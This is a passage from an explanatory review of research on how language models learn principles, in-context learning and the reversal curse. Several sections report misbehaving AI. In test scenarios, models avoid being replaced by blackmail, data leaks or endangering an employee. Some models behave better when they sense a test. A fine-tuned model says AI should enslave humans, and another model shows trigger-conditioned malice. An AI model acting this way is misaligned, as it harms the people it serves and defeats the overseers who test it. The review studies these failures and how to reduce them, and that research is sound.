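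However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and said so in their reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well when a prompt looks like a test. A model that is honest in tests but less honest elsewhere is responding to its context rather than following the principle it was supposed to learn, which applies in both cases.

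#### Rules and reasons

Two studies from 2026 examine whether teaching models the reasons for a principle helps. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns from synthetic documents about the principles its developers want it to follow.

In the first experiment, researchers trained two copies of a pretrained Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, in different ways. The first copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations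 were compatible with either principle, and the documents determined which one each copy learned from them.

The researchers then tested a more serious principle. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The training conversations were short and included no such opportunity. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

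| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 68% | 54% |
| Example answers with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the principles, then example answers | 5% | 7% |

The comparison used only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, without the rewards. With much more example data, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero with or without the documents, so the documents may mainly reduce the amount of example data needed. Li and colleagues also compared three written specifications with the same five rules. Adding the reasons for each rule helped, and so did adding more detailed rules. Reasons were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its own rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with more detailed rules.

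Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers generated the examples with instructions encouraging the model to discuss its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

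In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing the character and values it wants the model to have. In the tests, the AI itself faced the dilemma and had tools to act with. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced the rate to about 1%, as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. If the model had only learned what to do in familiar situations, advice to users should not have helped so much.

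It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused this result. The most important step in making the advice data was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and without this step the rate was 19%. Rewriting may have explained the reasons better, but it could also have improved the answers in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues also report that a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on examples resembling the tests, almost never committed blackmail in them. But this near-perfect score was a poor guide to its behaviour in situations far from that training, where it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such examples.

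#### Principles in the weights and in the prompt

These methods aim to put principles in the weights. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used synthetic documents to train small add-ons to a model, which anyone running it can strengthen or weaken. Although the training contained no harmful requests, the add-ons made the model better at resisting attempts to get around its rules. They also outperformed instructions in the prompt, particularly in long contexts and against attacks spread over several turns. If the architectural explanation were right, one would expect prompting to work better, since attention has direct access to a principle in the prompt. As with Gemini, models with stronger defences also refused more harmless requests.

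*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instead pairs each training prompt with a randomly chosen set of principles, so the model must learn to reason from whichever principles it receives. This should make a model better at applying a policy like the one about Alice's promise when the prompt contains it, but it does not give the model a principle to use when the prompt doesn't include one.

According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude focused on explicit principles, while the new one gives more weight to judgement in the situation. Li and colleagues' results offer some support for explaining rules, but judgement is harder to check for consistency, because a changed answer may reflect a relevant difference between situations.

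### When narrow training spreads

Post-training can also change a model far more broadly than its developers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans.

Training a model to write secretly harmful code also made it malicious elsewhere. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not become malicious elsewhere, so the code alone can't explain the change. One explanation, which fits the idea of personas, is that secretly harmful code implies a malicious assistant, and training on it makes the model more likely to act as one when answering other questions.

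Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for other influences. They found that narrow training shifted a model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, which would help explain how the behaviour spreads. They also tried different training schedules, but found no good example of a version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

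The narrow training changed answers to some questions much more than others. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which ones from the model's activations before that training, including activations from the version with only pretraining. So even when a small amount of later training changes answers across many contexts, what the model learned earlier influences where the change appears.

Emergent misalignment is strong evidence against the idea that models can only learn case by case, but a broad change in behaviour is not the same as a principle. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The model then behaved maliciously on other subjects only when the trigger was present, so its behaviour spread across subjects but still depended on a detail of the context.

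### Where moral training falls short

Ordinary post-training seems to improve consistency much less than these experiments suggest it could. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of five small models. They gave the models everyday dilemmas, such as whether Emma should disclose her health status. Choosing disclosure counts towards honesty and courage, among other values, while choosing silence counts towards privacy and independence. They used the models' choices across 1,360 dilemmas to estimate how strongly each model preferred each of 301 values.

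They also asked the models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, beginning with the values they preferred most. If a model has stable values, the values it favours in short answers should also appear early in its long ones, but the correlation was weak. Post-training modestly strengthened the correlation overall, but did not reliably improve agreement between longer answers of different lengths.

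This counts against the belief that post-training already gives models stable values. It is weaker evidence about what post-training could do, because nobody had trained these models to apply a stated principle in both kinds of answer. Some of the disagreement may also come from the measurement, since a person might put their most persuasive argument first even if another value mattered more to them. However, Nair and Wang did ask for the arguments in order of preference.

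Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, make a more direct case that moral training fails to generalise. They trained BERT, an early transformer, to say which moral concern a situation involves. The dataset gives the same label, subverting authority, to throwing a child out of his own birthday party and to not telling one's mother about smoking weed, although the two have little else in common. The model learned its training examples but did much worse on new ones. On one of the two moral datasets, increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to as many as 210,000 brought no improvement. When the task was only to judge whether a text was positive or negative, accuracy kept rising and approached 100%.

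The researchers conclude that models rely on resemblance between situations, although the moral question depends on something less visible. That may be right, but the labels could also be the problem. Many people would say that throwing a child out of his birthday party is mainly unkind. If raters applied the categories inconsistently, a model could memorise their labels without finding any rule that predicted new ones.

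Liu and colleagues studied Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, both more capable than BERT. They found that the more similar a model's internal representations of a new situation and a training example were, the more likely the model was to judge them the same way. This pattern held in at least 91% of test cases. A model that had learned a principle might also show it, because the model could represent two cases as similar when the same principle applies to both. Training the models to name the moral concern before giving a rule or judgement improved their answers, which fits the later finding that examples of correct behaviour alone teach a principle poorly.

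### A remedy and a cause

Every model in these experiments was a transformer with self-attention, so the results refute the claim that a transformer cannot learn to apply a principle beyond the cases in its training. They do not show why a model needed post-training to do this. Pretraining could still have caused the problem that post-training corrected.

Anthropic attributes the blackmail results to both pretraining and post-training. Kutasov and colleagues now think the model misbehaved mainly because post-training had not covered such situations, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They had also considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the tests gave it tools and a job to do. The model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continue it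 by acting like an AI from science fiction. It behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They tested this by changing the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They trained a pretrained model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none specifically about blackmail, and then gave it the same generic chat training as a comparison model. The stories alone reduced misbehaviour. A larger set of stories combined with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the improvement persisted through later training with rewards.

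This experiment took place after pretraining, but it trained the model to predict additional text with the usual loss. It is therefore also evidence that the content of the training text matters, as the many-authors argument would lead us to expect. The two explanations can both be partly right. Pretraining may supply the habit of doing what people in similar texts do, and post-training may replace it only in the situations its designers thought to include. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether those situations included a colleague trying to cancel someone else's meeting room booking.

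## What happens when attention or the training data is changed

Language models already rely heavily on their context before post-training. To find out whether this reliance comes from attention or from the training text, researchers train models from scratch, changing one and keeping the other the same. Most of these experiments use small models and artificial tasks, which take little compute to repeat and let researchers control exactly what the context contains.

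The architecture seemed the obvious explanation at first, because in-context learning drew attention with GPT-3, just as transformers were replacing recurrent networks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested both this explanation and a second one, that ordinary language has statistical properties that reward a model for using its context.

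### Bursty and Zipfian data

One of these properties is burstiness, which means that items come in clusters. The name "Maple" might appear ten times in one office conversation and then not at all in the next thousand. Another is that a few words are very common and most are rare. A Zipfian distribution describes this pattern:

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

Here x is a word's rank, with 1 for the most common, and α sets how uneven the distribution is. If α is 0, all words are equally common. If α is 1, roughly its value for natural languages, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one.

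Chan and colleagues varied these properties in a task with 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight images with their labels and then a ninth image for the model to label. Every character normally kept one label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, the ninth image's character had already appeared three times among the eight. A second character also appeared three times, so the model could not succeed by giving the most frequent label. The other sequences drew their characters at random from 1,600, so the ninth image's character would appear among the eight in only about one sequence in 200.

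In a bursty sequence, a model could either read the label from the context or remember it from earlier training. Two tests showed which it had learned to do:

1. To test in-context learning, the researchers took two characters that the model had never seen, showed four examples of each, and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random. The model then had to choose between 0 and 1 for a new example. Its weights held no answer, and guessing would be right half the time.
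2. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the ninth image's character out of the first eight. The context held no answer, and guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

A 12-layer transformer did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test as the share of bursty sequences rose. The same happened when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many different characters. A model can memorise a hundred labels fairly easily, but with 1,600 each label comes up less often, and copying from the context pays off sooner. (Rarity was not the whole explanation, because the model with 1,600 characters learned each one more slowly even after the same number of exposures.)

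In-context learning also grew stronger when the handwritten examples of each character varied more, and when each character had several possible labels. For each sequence, the researchers picked one of a character's labels at random and used it throughout. This resembles the many-authors argument, since the labels agree within a context and vary between contexts. A model that had memorised all of a character's labels would still need the context to select the right one.

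In these experiments, a model that was good at learning from its context was poor at memorising, and vice versa. Large language models do both, and so did the small transformer when its training data followed a Zipfian distribution. Chan and colleagues rotated and flipped the images to make 12,800 characters. With α at 0, the model learned to use its context but memorised nothing. With α at 1, it still used its context for new characters and also remembered the ten most common ones, which would make up about 29% of draws. With a more uneven distribution, it lost in-context learning. It did not memorise the rare characters at any setting.

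However, a character's label is an isolated fact. Rules about promises appear in many texts, worded in many ways, so it is unclear whether they would count as common or rare.

Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple recurrent network and with an LSTM, keeping the number of layers, layer size, number of parameters, training sequences and loss the same. They tried many training settings, but neither network ever scored above chance on the in-context test. Both also remembered labels less well than the transformer did, so they did not fail simply because they were relying on memory instead of context. Chan and colleagues concluded that in-context learning depended on both the architecture and the data.

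### Thirteen architectures on the same data

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, repeated the character task with 13 architectures of roughly equal size. In their best runs, all three kinds of recurrent network, including the LSTM, passed the in-context test. One successful run is enough to show that an architecture can learn the task, so these results refute any claim that recurrent networks cannot. The only architecture that never passed was a convolutional network whose weight for each earlier position does not depend on the input.

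On average, the recurrent networks still failed. Lee and colleagues attributed the networks' successes to luck in the search over training settings. Recurrent networks can therefore learn to use their context on this task, but they seldom do, whereas transformers learn to do so fairly reliably.

The results are less clear-cut for newer designs, where having attention did not determine which strategy a model favoured. When half of the sequences were bursty, the two architectures that strongly favoured using the context were Llama 2's design, which is a transformer, and Hyena, which has no attention. GPT-2's design, also a transformer, showed no such preference until the bursty share reached 90%. At that share, Mamba, H3 and RWKV, which all lack standard self-attention, also used the context consistently. Lee and colleagues suspect that the two transformers differed because they represent the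 order of tokens differently.

RetNet, another alternative to the transformer, was among the best models when the answer could come only from the context, such as replying "3" after seeing "a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b". But on the character task, where it could memorise instead, it learned to use the context in only 2 of 108 runs. A model that can use its context well may therefore not learn to do so if the training data allows another way to lower the loss.

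These tasks are very different from language, so Lee and colleagues also trained a model of each architecture, with about 33 million parameters, to predict the next token in short children's stories. They measured how much better each model predicted later tokens than earlier ones, as Olsson and colleagues had done. Most architectures showed the same sudden improvement that accompanies induction heads in transformers, although most of them have no attention heads. The two transformers and Mamba made the best use of earlier text.

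The models then completed prompts such as "Lilly ate ice cream. Lilly is", after several examples in the same form. In one version the researchers swapped "happy" and "sad" in every example, so a model had to follow the context against what it had learned from the stories. Most architectures failed. The clearest exception was Hyena, which has no attention and improved steadily with up to five examples of each kind. This is evidence against attention being what makes models favour their context over their weights, but it is weak, because Hyena's accuracy fell with more examples in the unswapped version and Lee and colleagues could not explain why.

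### Mamba and the transformer

Mamba is a state-space model whose updates depend on the current token, so it can keep some tokens in its state and ignore others. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) trained Mamba and transformer models from scratch on a range of tasks, with roughly equal numbers of parameters, and compared them at equal amounts of computation. Mamba matched the transformer at ordinary regression, in which a model has to work out a function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

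Each architecture also failed at something the other did easily. When the model had to return the partner of a given vector from 32 pairs in its context, Mamba's error was above 0.1 in every setting. In one setting it was 0.15, compared with less than 0.0001 for the transformers. Mamba did better on sparse parity, where each input is a row of ten numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the output is the product of two of them. The positions of those two numbers change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work them out from the examples. A two-layer Mamba learned to do this. A 24-layer transformer did no better than guessing after a million training steps, although it had direct access to every example.

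Park and colleagues built a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers that learned both tasks. The parity result may matter more than the hybrid for the question of causes, because it separates access to the examples from the ability to find the rule behind them, which the architectural explanation tends to conflate.

The ranking of architectures also changes with the artificial language. Park and colleagues trained models on the kind of text that Xie and colleagues had generated from hidden Markov models. The LSTM completed 96.4% of prompts correctly, Mamba 87.1% and the transformer 84.2%. The order was reversed on another test, in which the model has to learn a randomly generated grammar from examples. After 120 passes through the training data, the transformer scored 98.9%, Mamba 87.8% and the LSTM 73.5%.

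*Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) also found that Mamba did about as well as a transformer of the same size on several kinds of function, though two of three transformer runs did substantially better on decision trees. S4, an older state-space model whose updates do not depend on the current token, did much worse on linear regression. So two state-space models of the same size can differ more in performance from each other than one of them does from a transformer.

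Grazzi and colleagues then gave 27 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, to language models that others had trained, with five examples in each prompt. Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters came close to LLaMA with 7 billion and matched two other transformers, Pythia and GPT-J. This comparison uses the models most like those people use, but it is also the least controlled.

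| Comparison | Same data? | Same size? | What training rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, characters | yes | yes | label of the last image |
| Lee and colleagues, characters | yes | roughly | label of the last image |
| Lee and colleagues, children's stories | yes | roughly | next token |
| Park and colleagues, functions | yes | roughly | correct outputs |
| Park and colleagues, hidden Markov text | yes | no, 29 to 90 million parameters | next token |
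| Grazzi and colleagues, functions | yes | roughly | correct outputs |
| Grazzi and colleagues, language tasks | not for LLaMA | no | next token |

All the models within each row had the same training objective, so none of these experiments can show what next-token training contributes. Only the children's stories row combines readable text, next-token training and models of equal size, and those models were thousands of times smaller than a modern assistant.

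### Maintaining a belief and finding a token

The mixed results make more sense if using a context involves several tasks. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) separates three: combining different tokens into a piece of evidence, maintaining a belief as evidence accumulates, and finding the part of the context the belief applies to.

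Their basic task is a stream of inputs x and outcomes y, where

y = x · θ + noise

The model is not given θ, which stays the same throughout a stream, and must predict each outcome before receiving it. Its score is its regret, the total squared error over T steps in excess of the best possible predictor's. Low regret requires good predictions early on as well as at the end.

For maintaining a belief, Arda and colleagues begin with the simplest version of each architecture: one layer of attention without softmax, and one state-space layer with fixed updates. Both can weight past evidence only by its age. The best such attention layer gives equal weight to everything within a window, while the best state-space layer lets older evidence fade at a constant rate. For long streams, their regrets are approximately

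state-space: ζ√T  attention: (2/√3) ζ′√T

The quantities ζ and ζ′ depend on the task, and ζ′ is never smaller than ζ. Since 2/√3 is about 1.15, attention has at least 15% more regret. No model that weights evidence only by age can do better than the state-space layer.

The best window grows only with the square root of T. This is surprising because θ never changes and old evidence is as good as new, which would seem to favour equal weights over the whole context. The reason is that the weights are fixed in advance. If they are small enough to average a thousand observations properly, they add up to almost nothing after ten, so the model's first predictions reflect the evidence far too little.

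Real transformers are not limited in this way, because softmax makes the weights add up to 1 however many observations there are, and extra layers also help. So Arda and colleagues tested whether practical models still have the same tendency. They trained single-layer versions of a LLaMA-type transformer and of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, on one task where equal weights were best and another where fading weights were best. The transformer learned flatter weights than Mamba-2 in both. Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's on the first task, and the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's on the second.

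Starting training from weights chosen to favour the other pattern largely closed both gaps. This is good evidence that the architecture affected which solution the models learned most readily, although both could represent either one.

#### Looking something up by content

The balance shifts when the model has to find one particular item. Suppose an office channel contains bookings for R rooms and the assistant needs the latest message about the Maple room, wherever it is in the channel. Arda and colleagues study a mathematical version of this problem, in which each entry has one of R keys and each prediction depends on the latest entry with a given key.

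Softmax attention can keep every entry in the context and select the one that matches. Its vectors must be long enough to tell the keys apart, but the required length grows only with the logarithm of R, the number of rooms. A state-space model has to keep the candidates separate inside its state, so the width it needs grows almost in proportion to R. If R rises from 32 to 1,024, the logarithm doubles, while the state must become roughly 32 times as wide. Arda and colleagues describe this as attention's exponential advantage in width. Their proof covers state-space models that select by content only in the first layer.

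The advantage is specific to softmax attention. Without softmax, attention gives too much weight to near-matches, and at any fixed depth no amount of width or context fixes this. Linear attention, which some developers use because it needs less compute, lacks the softmax that makes the lookup sharp.

The experiments extend the result from the simplified model classes in the proofs to practical models. Two-layer models had to predict rewards in a task with 30 options, where the reward arrived late and a key linked it to the earlier situation. The researchers looked for the smallest width at which a model scored 0.8, where 1 is the score of the best possible predictor. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width the transformer needed stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose steeply. With 32 keys, a transformer without softmax stayed far below the best possible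 score, even though it kept its feed-forward layers. So did a Mamba-2 with fixed updates and a simpler way of writing to its state.

State-space models had the advantage when the relevant entry was always the same number of steps back. In that version, the lowest-memory transformer to reach 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the lowest-memory Mamba-2 to do so. For both versions, the researchers reported the best of several runs at each size, so the results show what the models can learn but not how often training succeeds.

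This is the strongest evidence so far for the architectural explanation, specifically for the claim that attention makes earlier details easier to retrieve. In a channel with many pending bookings, a transformer should find Alice's original request more easily than a state-space model of the same width. It could then tell Bob that the room is hers, but the same precise lookup retrieves Bob's cancellation just as easily.

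### Why in-context learning appears and fades

A model's reliance on its context can also change during training, even though its architecture stays the same. Chan and colleagues noticed that some of their transformers relied on the context early in training and more on their weights later. Singh and others reported in 2023 that in-context learning can disappear altogether after long training. In the 2025 follow-up, small models ended up recalling labels from their weights and using the context only to identify which labels were available. The follow-up also examined why in-context learning appears at all if it later disappears.

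Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that memorising them was useless and only the context could help. The model was then stuck for a long time, although one would expect this change to make in-context learning appear faster. It learned quickly only when the researchers gave it the second layer of a model that had finished training on fixed labels, and kept that layer unchanged.

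This happens because in-context learning and recalling labels from the weights use the same second layer. Learning to recall labels builds this layer, and a small change in the first layer is then enough for in-context learning, which therefore appears first. Recall takes longer because the model has to store thousands of labels. Once the model can recall them, the two strategies compete for the first layer. If recall has fully formed before the model is trained on any bursty sequences, in-context learning never appears.

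Singh and colleagues express this in a small mathematical model, which in simplified form is

loss = (E_context + μ) × E_weights + α C

The two E terms are each strategy's remaining error, C measures how much both use the first layer, and α (unrelated to the α in the Zipfian formula) sets the penalty for that. If μ were zero, removing either error would bring the product to zero, and the faster strategy would remain permanently. If μ is above zero, the context strategy always leaves some loss, and training eventually replaces that strategy.

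This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In the usual task, the context contains a different drawing of the same character, so matching it with the new image is slightly unreliable, whereas a memorised label is reliable. When the researchers made the two images identical, in-context learning persisted in their two-layer models and showed no sign of fading in 12-layer transformers with feed-forward networks. Attention was the same in both versions, but the context predicted the answer better when the images were identical.

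### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of the same change. In one of its three tasks, a transformer predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the balls drawn so far. Training uses a fixed set of D urns. The model could memorise these urns and use the balls drawn to identify the current one. Or it could learn to estimate the colour proportions directly from those balls, which works for any urn.

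Both strategies use the context. Memorising fits the training data better, because the sequences really do come from those D urns, but it requires the model to store all of them. The general method is simpler and also works on new urns. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that the balance between them after N training steps is

η = γ N^(1−a) ΔL − ΔK

where ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising, ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity, and γ and a are constants. The model's predictions are then a mixture in which memorising has the weight 1 / (1 + e^(−η)).

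If a is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and the penalty is 10, then after 2,500 steps η is 5 − 10 = −5 and memorising has a weight of less than 1%. After 10,000 steps the two strategies have equal weight. After 40,000 steps η is 10 and the general method has almost no weight. If more urns double the penalty to 20 and nothing else changes, the strategies take 40,000 steps to reach equal weight, four times as many as before.

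The real models behaved much like this. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs, and fitted three constants to some of the trained models' predictions. Across many model sizes and settings, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.97 in a regression task and agreed with the model 92% of the time in a classification task. The formula also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. Models with wider feed-forward layers memorised more, as though they were penalised less for complexity.

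The formula explains several earlier results. Chan and colleagues' larger set of characters made memorising more complex, which favoured using the context. Identical images removed most of memorising's advantage in fit, ΔL, and the formula predicts that when ΔL is near zero, memorising may never take over.

The simplicity explanation is harder to reconcile with the model that got stuck when only the context could help. If transformers prefer in-context learning because it is simple, they should have learned it easily when nothing else worked. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula applies only once both strategies explain the model better than cruder guesses do, so it cannot explain how either strategy forms. Singh and colleagues' shared second layer explains that better, although they tested it in much smaller models.

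Like an induction head, the general method for urns is a rule stored in the weights. It gives different answers for different urns because the evidence differs, and a model that loses it gets worse at new cases. Training made these transformers lose the more general of two ways of using the context.

On these tasks, attention is neither necessary for a model to learn to rely on its prompt nor enough to make it do so. Attention does speed up some of this learning, and it makes finding an item by its content far more efficient. But none of the tasks has a context containing an instruction that the model should refuse. The tests either count the label in the context as correct or treat context and memory as equally good. Under the policy on cancellations, following Bob's message is wrong even though it is in the context, so a model could get full marks on every one of these tests and still give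 away Alice's room.

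## What happens when next-token training is replaced

The experiments on attention kept the next-token objective. Changing the objective alone is difficult, because training a model to predict masked tokens usually also means removing the causal mask from attention. Researchers have studied the effects of replacing next-token training most closely through the reversal curse, a narrow failure in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question about B whose answer is A.

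A model can usually infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is stated in its prompt, but often cannot when it learned the fact in training.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote each fact in 30 wordings, always with the name first for some facts and always with the description first for others. They then asked the model about every fact in both directions.

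When the training text put the description before the name, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but gave the right description 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. When the training text put the name first, the model gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 0.0% of the time. It also gave the right name no more probability than a random one, so it had not learned the reverse direction even weakly.

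When the same facts appeared in the prompt after three worked examples, GPT-3 models of all sizes reversed between 96.7% and 100% of them. The models could not do this with facts stored only in their weights.

Larger models, more data and extra paraphrases did not help models reverse the facts they had learned. Neither did training on other facts stated in both orders, which should have taught the model that such facts are reversible. Berglund and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, but they cite work by Grosse and colleagues on pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues found that texts mentioning A before B helped a model predict B from A far more than texts in the opposite order.

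The result was milder with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the facts appeared in each order in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss private individuals.

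### Why learning one direction need not teach the other

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reversal curse with a very simple model. In its simplest form, the model is a table of scores with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. Softmax turns the scores in each row into probabilities.

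Training on "Tom" followed by "John" raises the score in Tom's row and John's column. Predicting "Tom" after "John" depends on the score in John's row and Tom's column, which this example doesn't change. If the table covers 800 tokens and John's row still contains only zeros, Tom gets a probability of 1 in 800, the same as every other token.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer whose weights start at zero. The probability of the trained direction approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse never rises above chance. They also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and another 60 in one order only. It learned its training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 missing reversals.

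The reversal curse occurs in the table of scores, which has no attention, so it does not require self-attention. The next-token loss is a more plausible cause. An obvious replacement, a symmetric loss, would teach both directions at once, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it might also teach a model to write "tall is John" after reading "John is tall".

Luo and colleagues derived equal probabilities for different prediction orders, but this does not solve the problem either. Their result applies to one text predicted in different orders, and "B is A" is a different text from "A is B".

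The same analysis covers chains of facts. A one-layer transformer that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate examples cannot directly infer that A leads to C, but it can if it writes out B first.

### Making the model predict A

Early evidence implicating next-token training came from comparing existing models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. But the two models differ in more than their training objective, so the gap may have other causes. The paper also reports that a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. This is better evidence, though the method changed both what the model had to predict and how it used attention, letting it attend in both directions.

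Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, separated these changes. They compared three ways of training on a fact "A is B", in which A is the source and B the target:

1. Next-token training has the model predict B after reading "A is".
2. Masked language modelling is the form of masked training used for BERT. It has no causal mask.
3. Masked fine-tuning puts a damaged copy of the fact before the complete one, as in "___ is B. A is B." The model reads from left to right and predicts the complete copy. To predict A, it has to use the B in the damaged copy.

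Masked fine-tuning keeps the causal mask and the ordinary next-token loss, but changes the examples so that the model sometimes has to work out A from B. If this is enough for the model to reverse a fact, then reversal does not require attention in both directions.

The researchers trained on many facts in both orders, then tested the reverse of facts that had appeared in only one order. In the simplest dataset, each fact was three tokens long. A second dataset contained comparisons between nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), and a third contained facts about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities.

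| Facts | Next-token training | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either masked method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense creatures | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The top row is the cleanest comparison because the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on the same facts. There, masked fine-tuning almost matched masked language modelling, even with the causal mask in place.

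The other two rows compare different pretrained models. Masked language modelling used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, while the other methods used Gemma 3, with 4 billion. The models also differ in age, design and pretraining text, so BERT's higher scores don't show that attending in both directions works better. The two Gemma columns differ too, since next-token training used the base version and masked fine-tuning used one already trained to follow instructions.

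The masked methods made reversal possible by hiding A, so that the model had to predict it from B. When the researchers hid other tokens but always left A visible (last column), reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets.

In a related experiment, researchers trained a model with masked language modelling but never hid B. The same failure then occurred in the forward direction: the model could not complete "A is ___", although B had been visible in every training example. A model can apparently use a token as a clue many times without learning to produce it.

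The successful models produced A only when the sentence used the reverse relation. Given the false beginning "glon are more dangerous than", they never answered "femp", so they had not simply learned that A and B go together.

### One fact or two entries

A person who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother seems to store one fact and use it in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a similar shared representation in their models. They recorded activations in the feed-forward layers when the model had to supply the missing name, and averaged the results over 20 facts. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, with no sign that the model had merged them.

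Even if a fact and its reversal have distant representations, the model might still get from one to the other by shifting its activations in the same direction for every fact. To test this, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original, and did the same for pairs of separate facts. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart.

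With masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, it mostly confused a fact and its reverse with two facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries instead of reversing a single fact.

The researchers acknowledge that a linear classifier could miss a more complicated connection. Separate entries also don't mean the model memorised the reverse sentence, because the reversed test facts never appeared in training. In their appendix, they accept that one could call this behaviour generalisation and treat separate storage as a question of implementation.

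### Stored evidence and attention routing

Masking A in "A is B" trains a model to predict A when B is to the right of the gap. In a reverse question such as "B is ___", B is to the left. The loss does not require a model that has learned the first task to be able to do the second. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that the training objective alone does not fully explain why these models do better on reverse questions.

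They study masked diffusion models, which learn by masked training and write text by repeatedly filling in gaps. In a one-layer version, B contributes to the score for A as the next answer by an amount

α Y_(A,B)

Y_(A,B) is the stored evidence, meaning how strongly the weights connect an input B to an answer A. The routing term α is the proportion of attention from the gap (___) that goes to B. Training on "___ is B" raises Y_(A,B). The same value applies to "B is ___", and only α differs between the two prompts.

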